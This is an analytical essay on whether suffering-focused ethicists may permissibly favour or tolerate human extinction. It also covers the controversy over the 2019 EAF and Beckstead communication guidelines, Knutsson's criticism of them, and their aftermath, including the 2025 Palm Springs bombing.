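People can doubt that preventing extinction is worthwhile without wanting to cause it. Anthony DiGiovanni argues that reducing extinction risk is not clearly good on balance, because a vast future might contain extreme suffering that no amount of happiness could make up for. DiGiovanni advises people who share this view to work on reducing s-risks, and argues against increasing extinction risk because doing so would discredit the cause and betray people with other values. It could also make lesser catastrophes that humanity might survive in a worse state more likely. Under most duty-based moral theories, deliberately making extinction more likely would be wrong, but choosing to work on another problem would not.

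Knutsson (2022), in the draft *Permissible moderate paths to human extinction*, is more permissive. He asks what people may do if they think extinction would be less bad than continued existence. He excludes killing everyone, forced sterilisation, and one website's call for activists to infiltrate and sabotage the programmes that protect Earth from asteroids. He thinks they may still do ordinary things, such as argue that governments should spend less on colonising space and more on preventing violence, advise officials, or support a medical technology because it would relieve a great deal of illness, even though it carries some risk of extinction. Society lets others do these things, and Knutsson finds nothing in these people's views that would make it wrong for them.

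Knutsson gives the example of a person with such views whose job is to watch for asteroids. He accepts that this person may have no right to let one hit the Earth, but he doubts that it is wrong for them to hold the job. He also notes that people who want to prevent extinction themselves sometimes support force, and cites Nick Bostrom's favourable remarks about a pre-emptive strike on a sovereign nation.

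Tomasik and Knutsson may both be right, because an act can be permissible and still unwise. But Tomasik wants people to concentrate on making a future in space more humane, while Knutsson thinks they may also argue for less of it. The disagreement about honesty is sharper. Knutsson says that if others may secretly exchange favours and leave out relevant information, so may people with his views on extinction, though he doesn't claim that anyone may. Vinding treats honesty as a firm principle, and Tomasik says that people who decide not to cooperate should not go out of their way to hide it.

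### What if success were certain?

Most of these reasons concern consequences, so a critic can say that the disavowals are only strategic. If Smart's ruler used a weapon that was sure to end all sentient life, there would be no one left to deal with, no reputation to lose and no survivors to suffer. If concerns about those consequences were the only reasons for restraint, the ruler should use the weapon.

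In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik considers the milder case of secretly cheating people who hold other values. He advises against it because one slip could ruin the cheater's reputation, and deceit may show in ways the cheater doesn't realise. He thinks it is best to become someone who really wants to help, though he admits this view may involve a little faith. His advice is sensible for people who have to live with others afterwards, but it doesn't fit the case of the ruler, who would not have to.

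One reply is that nobody will ever be in the ruler's position. A person who feels sure that a plan will end all suffering is far more likely to be deluded than right, and feeling surer does not change that. A strict negative utilitarian can fully accept this reply and so has a reason to reject every attempt a real person could make, but must still say that the imaginary ruler should go ahead.

Teo Ajantaival, who defends moral views that aim only to reduce what is bad, points to rule consequentialism as another source of restraint. On this theory, an act is right if it follows the rules that would have the best results if people generally adopted them, and a rule that allowed murder would have terrible results. A strict negative utilitarian cannot use this reply, because they judge each act by its own results. They can follow rules as a habit and calculate only in rare, critical cases, as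 Ajantaival also recommends, but according to Knutsson's earlier objection, the ruler's choice would be one of those cases.

Vinding appeals to character in a later essay, *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*. He supposes that we have no idea how our actions will turn out in the long run, and recommends relying on virtue when other moral views give no guidance. A general whose soldiers are torturing people should stop them, whatever the effects in a thousand years. Someone who has no idea of the long-run effects also can't use a calculation of them to excuse an atrocity. But the ruler knows exactly what the weapon will do, so virtue would stop the ruler only if it had moral weight of its own, even against a clear calculation. Vinding allows for this possibility, which the strict theory rules out.

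Ajantaival adds that people who care only about reducing what is bad can still believe in rights and duties. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that anyone gloomy enough to accept negative utilitarianism would reinterpret those too and decide that a painless killing does no harm. Ajantaival replied that rights reinterpreted this way would be only tools for reducing suffering, whereas a genuine right holds regardless of its effect on suffering. That seems correct, but it means that the protection against violence comes from outside negative utilitarianism.

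Ajantaival also suggests that murder could count as bad in itself, alongside suffering. But if the aim is to minimize murders, killing eight billion people could still be right if the future would otherwise contain nine billion murders. To rule out the ruler's act, a theory has to forbid murder even when it would prevent other murders.

Tomasik's list includes an unusual argument from Caspar Oesterheld, which does not depend on anyone surviving. If reality is large enough, it contains others who make decisions just as you do but hold different values. If you respect other people's values here, those distant decision-makers are more likely to respect yours where they are. A strict negative utilitarian could accept this argument because such cooperation would reduce suffering elsewhere, but it relies on very speculative claims about physics and decision-making.

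Moral uncertainty is a simpler reason for the ruler not to use the weapon. The ruler can be certain of its effects and still be unsure that only suffering matters. A person who believes negative utilitarianism can take that doubt into account, even though the theory itself gives it no weight. If they are 90% confident in the theory, there is a one in ten chance that they are about to destroy something of great value, and nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

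## Did the 2019 communication guidelines prevent harm or suppress a view?

Tomasik and Vinding could only recommend cooperation to their readers. In 2019 EAF tried to make similar advice a norm by asking people who wrote about suffering in the far future to keep possible extremists in mind. It did so in the guidelines that contain its three-belief analysis. Nick Beckstead wrote a companion set for longtermists. Beckstead, a philosopher, worked on grants at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist projects now called Coefficient Giving. Both documents circulated privately at first. That October Simon Knutsson wrote about them publicly and accused the people involved of suppressing ideas.

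### What the guidelines asked for

Vollmer and colleagues wrote the first version of EAF's guidelines in March 2019. They mainly asked writers to avoid leading readers to contemplate causing extinction. They asked writers to consider whether anyone, including people who heard a garbled version second-hand, could conclude that extinction was a good goal or that it would be good to disrupt efforts to prevent it. If such ideas were central to a text, EAF encouraged the writer to reconsider publishing it, though researchers could still share it privately. In general, EAF recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning how the future could be bad overall.

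EAF asked authors who did want to discuss the deeper questions to go beyond academic norms by including some of the best arguments against their own position and, where appropriate, mentioning that many effective altruists accept those arguments. It also asked them to promote compromise and to put graphic descriptions of suffering in context, since these might prompt rash decisions or make an unlikely outcome seem likely. The requests applied to all public communication, including personal blogs and scholarly papers.

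In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) asked longtermists to acknowledge that humanity might avoid extinction and still end up with a future full of suffering. Most of the field's leading organisations and researchers endorsed the guidelines, including the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (which works on AI alignment), Open Philanthropy, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord, Carl Shulman and William MacAskill.

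| Subject | EAF's requests to suffering-focused authors | Beckstead's requests to longtermists |
|---|---|---|
| The far future | Write about reducing s-risks, without mentioning how the future could be bad overall | Acknowledge that a future without early extinction could go badly |
| Values | Give strong arguments against your own view | Point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers may reject |
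| Extremism | Promote cooperation and compromise | Mention moral uncertainty, moral trade and the unilateralist's curse |
| Feedback | Consider consulting people with other views | For major works, consider consulting someone who knows the s-risk perspective |

Both documents told authors to put honesty first if it conflicted with cooperation. Beckstead specified that nobody should cite work that did not deserve it on its merits, or treat an idea as more plausible than they thought it was. EAF said it was not asking anyone to lie or distort their views. But an author can leave a subject out without lying, so the honesty rule did little to stop authors from withholding pessimistic arguments.

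Both documents also included nearly the same passage on violence. It stated that nobody who committed or advocated severe violence that was plainly wrong by common-sense standards was welcome in the effective altruism community, whatever good they hoped to do. In Beckstead's examples, a charity director who lies to donors does not cross this line, because lying isn't violent. Nor does an activist who breaks into a factory farm and badly injures a guard in self-defence, because people might disagree about whether that was wrong. By the same test, the rule would seem not to cover someone who quietly sabotaged an asteroid-monitoring programme. EAF condemned sabotage elsewhere in its document, but the gap is odd because the rule grew out of worry about extinction.

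EAF asked people to report such advocacy to Jonas Vollmer, and Beckstead named Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy and Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism as contacts. Both EAF and Beckstead also wanted to know if someone was seriously considering or discussing such violence, though neither proposed excluding people for discussion alone. Reporting might catch a real plan early. It could also make a philosopher hesitate to think aloud about when killing is justified, since Zabel helped investigate grants for a major funder.

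EAF openly acknowledged concerns other than violence. It expected any attempt to cause extinction to fail or backfire. It also feared that people would mistrust it and exclude it from valuable networks and from work on AI alignment, and that a bad reputation would put off talented recruits and large donors. If suffering-focused altruists became a despised group, they could achieve nothing further. In return for careful communication, EAF expected regular retreats with leading alignment researchers, advice from senior people and better access to donors.

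Some of this access had already begun. In May 2019 EAF held a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area for 21 researchers from leading institutes and AI companies, including DeepMind and OpenAI. Stefan Torges, EAF's co-executive director, later credited Beckstead with inviting several people to the retreat EAF hosted that month.

### Knutsson's criticism

Knutsson had worked at EAF's research arm and was a doctoral student at Stockholm University when Torges sent him both documents on 18 July 2019. In the covering message, which Knutsson (2019) quotes in *Problems in effective altruism and existential risk and what to do about them*, Torges described a "coordinated effort" in which EAF would promote "future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". He thought this worthwhile because more widely read texts would take EAF's perspective into account. EAF had already been able to comment on important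 80,000 Hours material and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk.

EAF was awarded $1 million that same month, according to the grants list of Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving. Beckstead and Zabel were the grant's investigators.

Knutsson also objected to the texts that EAF suggested citing for opposing views and for moral uncertainty. The list included Beckstead's doctoral dissertation and work by Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord and Shulman, all of whom had endorsed Beckstead's guidelines. These were obvious people to cite for the optimistic side, and EAF only said that authors "could consider" the texts. Knutsson thought an earlier version might have put this more strongly, but EAF would not let him see it again. Even with the milder wording, Beckstead had a conflict of interest, because he investigated a grant to an organisation that was recommending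 his dissertation.

On 26 July Torges asked Knutsson whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of *The world destruction argument*, which a journal had already accepted. Knutsson refused and said he reacted negatively to the question. Torges did not press him, and the paper kept its title. Torges also asked whether he could tell "Nick", presumably Beckstead, that Knutsson was uncomfortable endorsing the guidelines because of his academic position. Torges compared this to the reservations of the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford.

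Other parts of the case rest on Knutsson's account of what people told him. He says he was told, in essence, that he could probably get funding in future if he followed the guidelines. He gathered from an EAF manager that the grant might not have been made if EAF had not written the guidelines. He reports that Vollmer spoke to someone who was about to post about replacement arguments on the Effective Altruism Forum, and said he might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing. Torges contacted a philosophy professor who had given a seminar arguing that it is not unreasonable to think extinction would be good overall. Knutsson did not know what Torges said, and thought it would have been fine to ask the professor to be careful about extremists.

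Knutsson then asked both organisations whether the grant had depended on the guidelines, or on EAF not writing favourably about pessimistic views. Open Philanthropy replied that it had nothing to add to its public grant page. According to *Message exchange with EAF* (Knutsson, 2019), Torges first said he could not share further information, and later that EAF was not interested in engaging with Knutsson on the issue. Beckstead had not answered a January 2020 message by the end of that month.

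### What can be said about motive

Knutsson suspects that Beckstead may have used the grant to spread his own ethical views and suppress competing ones. He doubts that fear of violence was the only motive, because the endorsers had themselves promoted consequentialist views that can justify killing. He thinks they were more worried about killing that would prevent a vast and valuable future.

This argument is less convincing than the documents he quotes. People can defend one consequentialist theory and still fear that another could lead someone to cause harm. Beckstead also warned his own side that discussing matters of cosmic importance alongside consequentialism raises the risk of harmful acts, and he recommended articles that argue against such acts. EAF had openly given its interest in donors and access as a reason for the guidelines, so showing that it had motives other than preventing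 violence doesn't show that its stated justification was false.

The public grant page supports part of Knutsson's suspicion about money. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had felt ambivalent about EAF's work to date, and that work like EAF's needed careful communication and "could be counterproductive otherwise". A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to put more emphasis on objectives that different value systems share. So the funder wanted to influence how its grantees approached the subject, but the page doesn't mention the guidelines or show that the money depended on them.

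In its review of 2019, EAF said that it had worked with Beckstead to develop the guidelines and expected them to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, citing the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. This makes it hard to treat the grant and the guidelines as unrelated, but it doesn't show that adopting the guidelines was a condition of the grant. A grantee can adopt a policy because it hopes a funder will approve, even if no one demanded it.

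Pressure of this kind is hard to document because nobody needs to issue a threat. Luke Kemp and a co-author later described losing friends and collaborators over a paper that criticised research on existential risk. The disputes were partly about whether they should publish it and whether potential funders would turn against them.

Knutsson acknowledges that he lacks conclusive evidence for everything he raises, and he does not attribute malicious intentions to anyone at EAF. He also calls it a fair objection that he should have asked the people he criticised for comment before publishing. One forum user thought his essay contained some reasonable evidence of bias but overstated it, which seems about right. The documents show a coordinated attempt to reduce the promotion of a philosophical view, by people with a financial relationship that most readers would not have known about, but they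 don't show that anyone paid EAF to stay silent.

EAF published the guidelines in December 2019, two months after Knutsson's essay, saying it agreed with some community members who had asked for transparency. In the same review, it listed its handling of the guidelines among its mistakes. It had not sought feedback systematically enough, which had left some people in its network dissatisfied, and it thought it should have published the full text sooner.

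### Did both sides give up as much?

When EAF published its review, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the exchange was lopsided. Traditional utilitarians already think astronomical suffering would be terrible, so they can easily mention it, but EAF's side had to present arguments against its own values. Nobody, the commenter said, was asking longtermists to explain why one might give suffering more weight than happiness.

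Vollmer answered that both documents recommended representing one's own views honestly while mentioning moral uncertainty and the arguments that mattered to other people. He also thought balanced writing would persuade more people in effective altruism to take suffering-focused ethics seriously, and said most feedback had been positive. The commenter accepted that the arrangement might still be fair, but maintained that the two sides had to do different things.

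The complaint is partly right. Besides mentioning bad futures, Beckstead wanted longtermists to point out when their claims assumed that it is very valuable for many flourishing generations to exist, or that future lives will be good on average, which are the premises suffering-focused readers are most likely to dispute. He also recommended several suffering-focused essays as background reading. But longtermists could flag an assumption in one sentence, and he didn't ask them to present the best case against it. EAF asked its own side to present the best case against its views and to say less about its most distinctive conclusion.

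Whether the bargain was worthwhile depends on what a suffering-focused person wants. Those who mainly want research on s-risks gained collaborators and a wider audience, but the bargain could be a loss for those who think it important to persuade people that suffering matters more than happiness.

The commenter also asked where the limits lay. Vollmer replied that arguing against working on extinction risks seemed fine, but that advocating voluntary extinction might inspire riskier content, depending on the framing and context. This reply is more permissive than the written advice to avoid mentioning how the future could be bad overall, since that is a central reason someone might give for working on something else.

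### What became of the guidelines

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) inherited EAF's commitment to the guidelines. It planned to reassess the costs and benefits at the end of 2020 but postponed this. *CLR's Annual Report 2021* says that, after talking to Open Philanthropy staff, CLR extended its commitment until at least the end of 2022 and planned a more thorough review. That appears to be its last public statement on whether the guidelines were in force.

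The Center was still cautious in 2022, though its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* did not mention the guidelines. It said that it was careful in how it communicated about s-risks and that this limited its outreach. It considered drawing more attention to s-risks potentially harmful, so much of its research remained unpublished. The 2023 review, by then director Clifton, does not mention the guidelines either, and reports that Torges had left. EAF ceased operations in 2025, according to the Center's *Transparency* page, which was updated in October 2026 and lists no communication guidelines.

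The Center now describes its ethics in broader terms. On its *About us* page, it says that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering, but that it works within "commonsensical value pluralism" with a strong focus on cooperation. It still depends on the relationships that EAF was anxious to protect. In its *2025 Plans*, it made expertise and collaboration with AI safety researchers, leading AI companies and government institutes its main focus for the year. The Center therefore has reasons to avoid language that suggests it wants everyone to die, whether or not the old document still applies.

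Suffering-focused organisations had an obvious occasion to restate their position on violence after the Palm Springs bombing in May 2025, but none seems to have issued a prominent response. Torres noted in Truthdig that most antinatalists, including Benatar, explicitly reject violence.

### Does saying less make violence less likely?

There were no known attacks before the guidelines, so if there were none afterwards, the guidelines may have worked or may never have been needed. There is also little direct evidence of suppression. Knutsson's paper appeared as he wrote it, and Vinding and others went on publishing books and essays about suffering-focused ethics, but there is no way to count the essays people decided not to write.

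The bombing offers some evidence that dangerous readers find their ideas in fringe online spaces, which a norm among effective altruists could hardly have affected. Gary Mosher had promoted efilism for years in hundreds of YouTube videos, as the Long Beach Post reported in *Efilism, the ideology behind the Palm Springs bombing, has been spread online*. According to an analysis for GNET (2025), a network that studies extremism and technology, the attacker understood that efilism was unknown outside a few such spaces. His website answered questions that outsiders were likely to ask.

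Staying quiet also did little to protect negative utilitarianism's reputation. Futurism traced the bomber's promortalism to negative utilitarianism, which it described as limiting suffering while maximizing pleasure, a description closer to traditional utilitarianism. A writer in The American Spectator called efilism "simply a negative utilitarian philosophy". EAF was right that one violent person could damage the reputation of a set of ideas, but the confused coverage is a reason for people who understand those ideas to explain them in public.

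Open discussion could raise or lower the risk of violence. Suppose a pessimistic essay convinces 200 new readers that the future will be bad, and each of them then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of turning violent. The essay adds 200/100,000 = 0.002 expected attacks. Suppose it also argues against violence and reaches 100 people who already held the view from watching efilist videos. If it lowers each one's chance of violence by 1 in 20,000, it prevents 100/20,000 = 0.005 expected attacks, and publishing it is better. If it reaches only 20 of them, it prevents 0.001, and publishing it does more harm than good.

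These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The case for speaking up depends on people drawn to efilism reading careful philosophers and listening to them, and there is no evidence that many do. There is also no known example of such philosophers creating new extremists, which is the risk that the case for silence depends on.

Some of EAF's advice makes sense on either assumption. An author who argues that the future will be bad can explain in the same essay why violence would make it worse, and leave out methods of destruction, without giving up any of the argument. The advice not to mention how the future could be bad overall is harder to defend. It restricts honest philosophical work for a benefit nobody has shown. It may also mean that readers who already expect a bad future hear about it only from people who see nothing wrong with using force to prevent that future.
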